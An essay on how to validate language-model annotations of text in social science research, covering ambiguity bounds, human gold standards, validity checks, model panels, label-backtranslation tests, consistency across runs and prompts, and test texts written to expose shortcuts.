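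The random subset is essential because models can all agree on a text that has two good readings. The people who judge the subset should call a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label, because overlooking an ambiguous text may make the bounds exclude a defensible answer, while wrongly calling a clear text ambiguous only makes them wider than necessary. The simple formula assumes that the labels of the clear texts are correct. In an extended version, people also correct those labels in the subset.

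The bounds on a difference between two groups are wider than the bounds on either group's share. Suppose the positive share lies between 30% and 45% for party A and between 20% and 32% for party B. The difference could be anywhere from −2 to +25 percentage points, so the researcher can't tell which party is more positive. These extremes occur only if one party's ambiguous texts are all positive and the other's are all negative. If the researcher can justify treating both parties' ambiguous texts the same way, the difference is 10 points when those texts count as negative and 13 when they count as positive.

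Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread. Their agreement figures imply that the three annotators disagreed on about 2% of texts in the task about attacks on opponents, but about 70% in the task about emotive language. Some of these disagreements were probably mistakes. But if every one counted as ambiguity, the bounds for emotive language would be about 70 percentage points apart, and the researcher would have to define "emotive" more clearly before estimating how common it is.

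## Whether human labels should outrank other evidence

When researchers correct a model's estimate with a human-labelled subset, they assume that the people are right wherever the two disagree. The case against this assumption is short:

1. A standard should be more accurate than what it tests.
2. On some tasks, models are at least as accurate as the annotators a researcher can get.
3. On those tasks, human labels therefore can't be the standard.

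*AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how political scientists use language models, comes close to this argument. It calls human-coded gold standards "less secure" now that models match or exceed people on some tasks, and predicts that construct validity and robustness will matter more as a result. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, argue that researchers who use a cheap or old model still need a gold-standard sample to check it, but that a leading model can label that sample instead of a person.

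In one of Bisbee and Spirling's examples, people had coded 28% of a set of social media posts as offensive. GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 15% of the inoffensive posts and missed more than a third of the offensive ones. Bisbee and Spirling warn that such lopsided errors can make their method of correcting estimates fail, so a researcher needs to know about them. Using a stronger model as the reference could hide these errors. Suppose 280 of 1,000 posts are offensive and a cheap model misses 100 of them. If the stronger model misses 80 of the same 100, the cheap model will seem to have missed only 20 of 200 offensive posts, or 10%, when it actually missed 36%.

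### Does a standard have to be more accurate?

A less accurate standard can be better if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the models it tests. For example, a task might have two categories and annotators who are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A strong model might be right 97% of the time, but model A, which is being tested, repeats all of the strong model's mistakes.

| | Actually right | Score against the annotators | Score against the strong model |
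|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 86% | 98% |
| Model B, with independent errors | 96% | 87% | 93% |

The first premise is too simple, because the annotators' labels put A and B in the right order and the strong model's labels don't, even though the annotators make more than three times as many mistakes.

People don't always err independently of models either, as the speed-dating transcripts showed. But models also make errors that can vary with the characteristics of the people a researcher is studying. Pita describes work by Ashwin and colleagues, who had four models apply 19 codes to 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 codes, the best model's errors, measured against trained sociologists' labels, depended on who was speaking. For the low educational ambition code, the errors were large enough to reverse a relationship in the data. A classifier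 trained on the sociologists' labels had this problem with only one code, which Pita takes as proof that the task wasn't just too hard.

That inference is a little hasty. Törnberg (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* that a classifier trained on people's labels also learns to reproduce their mistakes. If the sociologists had judged refugees and hosts by different standards, the classifier would have copied those standards and looked unbiased. The comparison therefore shows that the models and the sociologists differed systematically, but blaming the models requires a further reason. The sociologists' training and detailed scheme provide one, though it is not conclusive.

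The second premise, that models are sometimes more accurate, can only be tested against a separate standard. Omar and colleagues note that in real data one usually doesn't know whether a model annotates better than people do. Researchers who claim that it does have mostly relied on better human labels. Bermejo and colleagues, for example, scored models and students against labels from experts who had discussed each article. Such results are a good reason to stop treating a student's or crowd worker's label as the standard, but they can't justify dropping expert labels, because the results depend on them.

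### When people define the construct

For some constructs, it makes little sense to say that a model is more accurate than people in general. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring sentiment news with transformer-based language models*, wanted a daily index of the mood of financial news as people interpret it. They had 444 people rate 588 articles and used the consensus to compare FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, with word-counting dictionaries. If most readers take an article as bad news, it is bad news for the purposes of this index, and a model that labels it good is wrong even if the label reflects sounder economics. A model could still be better than any single participant at predicting how the others will rate an article.

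When a codebook sets a rule, such as excluding riots from protests, annotators only apply the rule, and they can misapply it. Ludwig and colleagues define a model's error relative to the label the researcher would assign after careful reading, which gives authority to whoever wrote the definition. But the researcher can also mislabel texts when tired. If a model labels a text differently and the researcher rereads it and finds that a clause in the codebook supports the model's label, that label should replace the original human one.

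The definition of the construct should therefore take precedence, along with the considered judgement of the people entitled to interpret it. Depending on the study, these people may be ordinary readers or the researcher who wrote the codebook. Annotations are evidence of that judgement, but sometimes poor evidence, and other evidence can outweigh them.

### Kinds of validity

Few published studies use much evidence beyond human labels. In their audit of 50 measurement tasks, Desai and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six kinds. They illustrate these kinds with a hypothetical study in which a model labels residents' written answers about how safe their neighbourhood feels.

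| Kind of validity | What the researcher asks | A check in the neighbourhood study |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | See whether the overall distribution is believable |
| Convergent | Do they match an accepted measure of the same construct? | Compare them with researchers' labels on a representative sample |
| Discriminant | Do they really measure some related idea? | Try answers that dislike the area for reasons other than safety |
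| Predictive | Do they go with outside facts that they should go with? | Compare them with records of working street lamps |
| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory and earlier research would suggest? | Compare them with measures of social cohesion |
| Content | Do they cover every part of the construct? | See whether traffic counts, if the definition includes it |

Agreement with human labels is a form of evidence for convergent validity. Researchers used convergent evidence in 38 of the 50 tasks (39 by another count in the same paper) and reported no validation in 8. In 28 of the other 42 tasks, they reported only one kind of validation.

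In 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with other software, sometimes alongside human labels. Eight of these tasks used an off-the-shelf tool. In six of those eight, nobody had checked that the tool worked on the task, so the model's agreement with it is very weak evidence that the model classified the text correctly.

One human check covered 50 of 68,000 posts. A category that makes up 2% of posts would be missing from more than a third of random samples that small.

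Desai and colleagues worry that checking only against earlier measurements will carry old conceptual mistakes into new systems. The same concern applies to human labels. If annotators have always coded every complaint about a neighbourhood as fear, a model that matches them will do the same, and only a discriminant check is likely to reveal the mistake.

### Facts outside the text

The clearest alternative to a human label is a record of the right answer, which exists for Törnberg's task of guessing a politician's party from one tweet. On the American part of his data, 500 tweets split evenly between the two parties, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the majority vote of three experts. Individually, the experts averaged 83.0% and crowd workers 80.4%. When ten crowd workers labeled each tweet, their most common answer was right 85.4% of the time, close to the experts'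 majority vote.

One tweet praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly guessed a Republican, and when Törnberg asked why, its answer linked the subject to opposition to abortion. He cautions that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact. If the experts' majority vote had been the reference label, GPT-4's correct answer would have counted as a mistake.

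The experts' vote was wrong on 14% of the tweets and GPT-4 on 6.6%. If the experts' vote had been the reference, GPT-4 would have scored between 79% and 93%, depending on how many tweets both got wrong. Even the highest possible score would have been slightly below its actual accuracy of 93.4%.

This is strong evidence that even a model as old as GPT-4 can be more accurate than experts. But the task didn't need human labels, because each author's party was already on record. Party is also a fact about the author, not the text. Törnberg's sample included birthday wishes to staff, which have no political content to interpret even though their author belongs to a party. No comparable record exists for whether a tweet attacks an opponent, and Törnberg considers careful validation on each task essential.

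### Panels of models

If no record exists, a researcher can have several models label the texts and trust the labels they agree on, as Haman did for ContentBench, his benchmark of posts about academic research. He required three models to agree, and two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had each written half of the posts. Posts that models write to fit a set of categories are probably easier for models to classify than posts by people who have never heard of the categories. Requiring all three models to agree also removed many of the hard posts.

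Suppose three models label 1,000 texts, 800 easy and 200 hard, with two possible labels. Each model is right on 98% of the easy texts and 70% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent. All three would agree on about 753 easy texts and 74 hard ones, so the filter would cut the share of hard texts from 20% to 9%. About 7% of the remaining hard texts would be mislabeled. A fourth model of the same ability would score 95% on the filtered texts, although its true accuracy on the full set is 92%. If the models shared errors, its score would be even higher. Haman's own check of the labels would catch some of the wrong ones, but it couldn't bring back the texts that the filter had removed.

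Disagreement within a panel of models is in some ways more informative than agreement, because it can reveal errors without any human labels. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, had three current models label the client's emotion in 705 turns. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same label on only 65.2%. If each turn has one right label, at least one of the two was wrong on the other 34.8%, so they can't both be more than about 83% accurate. The study chose GPT-5.6 Luna for the full job because it was affordable and agreed with the other two models (on 69.9% and 67.2% of turns). Choosing by agreement is a sensible way to avoid an outlier, but it would also favour a model with the most typical mistakes.

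Panels of models also tend to agree least on the categories where researchers most need help. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) compared eight models on four collections of dialogue and found agreement of 59% to 69%. In the collection with the highest figure, agreement reached 83% on positive emotions. Neutral and positive emotions accounted for much of the overall agreement, while rarer emotions remained difficult. A researcher studying grief could use such a panel for little more than finding texts that someone should read.

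### Rebuilding a text from its label

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes a test that needs neither human labels nor a second model. Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, argues that human annotators are inconsistent because they learn as they go and lose concentration. Averaging several people helps only if there are many of them and their errors centre on the truth. The alternative is to ask whether a label contains enough information to rebuild something like the original text:

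1. The model labels a passage $y$ with, say, "negative". Call this label $\hat\beta$.
2. Given the label and a broad description of the passage's subject, length and style, the model writes $N$ new passages, $f(\hat\beta)_1$ to $f(\hat\beta)_N$.
3. A program turns every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how closely the new ones resemble the original, using the cosine of the angle between the lists:

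$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(y,\, f(\hat\beta)_i\right)$$

4. To find out what a good value of $\tau$ looks like, the program puts one of the model's own "negative" passages in the place of the original and repeats the calculation many times. The label fails if the original's $\tau$ is unusually low by comparison.

Two further tests, which Hansen calls annotation backtranslation and separation, guard against circularity. In annotation backtranslation, the model labels the passages it wrote, and each label must match the one the passage was written for. Separation requires passages written for different labels to be sufficiently different from each other. If either test fails, the result for the original passage is uninformative.

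In one example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled a paragraph about market risks from a bank's annual report as negative. The label passed because the model recognised all 100 of its own negative passages and the original's $\tau$ was 0.623, above the cut-off of 0.621. The margin was small, presumably because paragraphs about a bank's risks are similar whatever their tone.

Hansen tried the method on five passages, including a speech, a news headline and a Reddit comment:

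| What the model labelled | Labels that passed, out of five |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, three categories | 5 |
| Sentiment, five categories | 3 |
| Clear or vague | 2 |
| Focus on past, present or future | 4 |
| Whether a topic that is present is discussed | 4 |
| Whether a topic that is absent is discussed | 3 |

The test rejected some labels for good reason. The model wrongly found the topic of investments in the bank's paragraph, and that label scored 0.55, below the cut-off of 0.59. The sentiment label for a sarcastic exchange between several Reddit users also failed, and a human reader would struggle to label that exchange too. But the test also rejected some sensible labels. For example, the model correctly labeled a bank's earnings call as discussing technological developments, and that label failed. Because the test checks whether a label captures the gist of a passage, it suits a construct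 like overall sentiment better than a detail mentioned in passing.

Hansen identifies one kind of error that would go undetected. If the model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them, the two mistakes cancel. Hansen considers this highly unlikely. Two separate mistakes do sound unlikely, but a single misunderstanding can have nearly the same effect when one model does both jobs. For example, a model that takes "hostile" to mean "full of swear words" would label a sweary joke between friends as hostile. Asked for hostile tweets, it would write sweary ones, which resemble the joke. It would recognise its own tweets, and they would differ from the polite ones it writes for "not hostile". The wrong label could therefore pass all three tests.

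Hansen checked the test by comparing its results with a manual reading of the passages, and found that every label that passed seemed appropriate. So a careful human reading was the standard for a method meant to work without one. I think the test is still useful, because it can cheaply expose a vague category or a badly worded prompt before anyone pays for annotators. But a pass can't establish that the model applies the label in the sense the researcher intended.

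### The same answer every time

Checking consistency takes even less work, since the researcher only has to ask the model again. In *LLMs for Reliable and Robust Emotion Annotations in Financial Corpora*, Brunner (2026) relied on consistency to study emotions in companies' earnings calls, where several readings are often reasonable and no gold standard exists. GPT-4o first summarised the managers' prepared remarks, then used the summary to label each utterance and explain the label. Brunner ran ten versions of this system, varying the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) and whether the model received information about the speaker's voice.

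Low temperatures gave stable labels and explanations grounded in the text. The stability is partly arithmetic. A temperature of $T$ raises each label's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "anxious" a probability of 0.55 and "confident" 0.45 at a temperature of 1, two runs will match about half of the time. At 0.1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and two runs will match 79% of the time, even though the underlying probabilities are the same and "anxious" is still the likelier label.

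Repeatability can change without a matching change in accuracy. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), higher temperatures generally made three models less repeatable, but their accuracy did not fall uniformly. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, lists other sources of variation, such as numerical rounding, and advises researchers to treat a model's output as a draw from a distribution.

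Brunner also looked for outside support. Graduate students who knew the field slightly preferred the low-temperature system's output, but the order in which they saw the options may have influenced them. They had no reliable preference between prompts with and without the voice information. Within each version of the system, more consistent explanations were weakly associated with more consistent labels. A low score on such measures is a warning, but even a high score doesn't establish whether the utterance was anxious.

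Repeating one prompt is also the easiest version of the test. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated scores for language learners' writing, in which repeated runs of one set-up had an alpha of 0.93. When the calculation also counted differences between prompts and between models as error, the equivalent figure was 0.74. Adding runs barely improved reliability, but spreading the same number of calls over several prompts and models improved it a great deal. In the same simulation, a combined score that met every usual benchmark for agreement still rewarded long answers, which only human checks and specially designed test texts could reveal.

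Real prompts can do worse than this. Pita reports that on one collection of comments, a model found appeals to authority 96% more often than human coders did. When the prompt included worked examples, the model found them 38% less often than the coders did. A researcher could have noticed the change without human labels, but someone had to read the comments to know which count was closer, or that both were far off.

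### Fit with theory and later events

The best case for letting other evidence overrule human labels comes from research on political parties' manifestos. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues had models summarise manifestos and place each party on six policy scales. The scores typically correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92, close to the correlation expected between two separate expert surveys. They also correlated above 0.95 with scores the models produced three months later.

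The models then scored the agreements that parties sign when they form a coalition, for which no expert survey exists. Theory predicts where a coalition's policy should fall relative to its member parties' positions, and the models' scores fitted the predictions significantly better than traditional hand-coding did. This counts against the hand-coding, since random errors would weaken the pattern that theory predicts. But the theory could be wrong, and a model trained on many texts about coalitions might place an agreement where commentators would expect it, regardless of its actual content. Researchers who choose a measure because it fits a theory also can't use that measure as an independent test of the theory.

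On decentralisation, the models' scores differed from the experts'. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to parties avoiding unpopular positions in their manifestos, and they see it as a finding about parties, not a flaw in the method. That is plausible, because experts know how a party behaves, while the models in this study scored only what the party wrote. If so, the experts and the models measured different things, and neither should outrank the other. But explanations like this are easy to invent for any mismatch, so this one needs its own evidence, such as a check of whether the manifestos really are silent on decentralisation.

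Labels can be tested against later events, and nobody's theory or judgement can influence the result. Wagner and Metzler's *When the crowd speaks* used ChatGPT 5.1 to label more than eight million Reddit posts about investing and turned the labels into a daily index of investors' mood. The index moved with established indicators, and changes in it contained statistically significant information about short-term market prices.

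This may be enough validation for forecasting prices, but it is weaker evidence that the labels measure mood. An index can predict prices because the model picks up which subjects people are discussing, and wrong labels on single posts can cancel out over a day. Most of the posts are also older than the model, so its training data may have described what markets did next. If that knowledge affected the labels, the index will predict future prices less well than these results suggest.

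### Texts written to catch a shortcut

All of this evidence concerns the model's final labels. Pita argues that researchers should also test how the model reaches them. Pita's proposal, grain calibration, splits a construct into parts. For example, a text that expresses the moral value of care must present someone as suffering, and its author must treat that suffering as morally relevant and take a stance towards it. The model judges each part separately and quotes the words that support its answer, and a written rule combines the answers into a label. When the label is wrong, the researcher can see which part failed. The parts still need checking, however, and a model can quote a relevant phrase without having relied on it.

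Specially written texts are a more direct test. Pita describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who suspected that models judged whether one sentence follows from another by how many words the two shared. They wrote pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The models, which included BERT, were right on less than 10% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50% and expert annotators reached 97%. Those models are old, but the design would work for any construct. A researcher who suspects that a model confuses swearing with hostility can write 50 friendly tweets with swear words and 50 polite insults. The labels for these tweets are about as reliable as human labels can be, because the researcher wrote each text to fit the definition. However, real tweets are rarely so clear, so a model can pass this test and still fail on the texts in the study.
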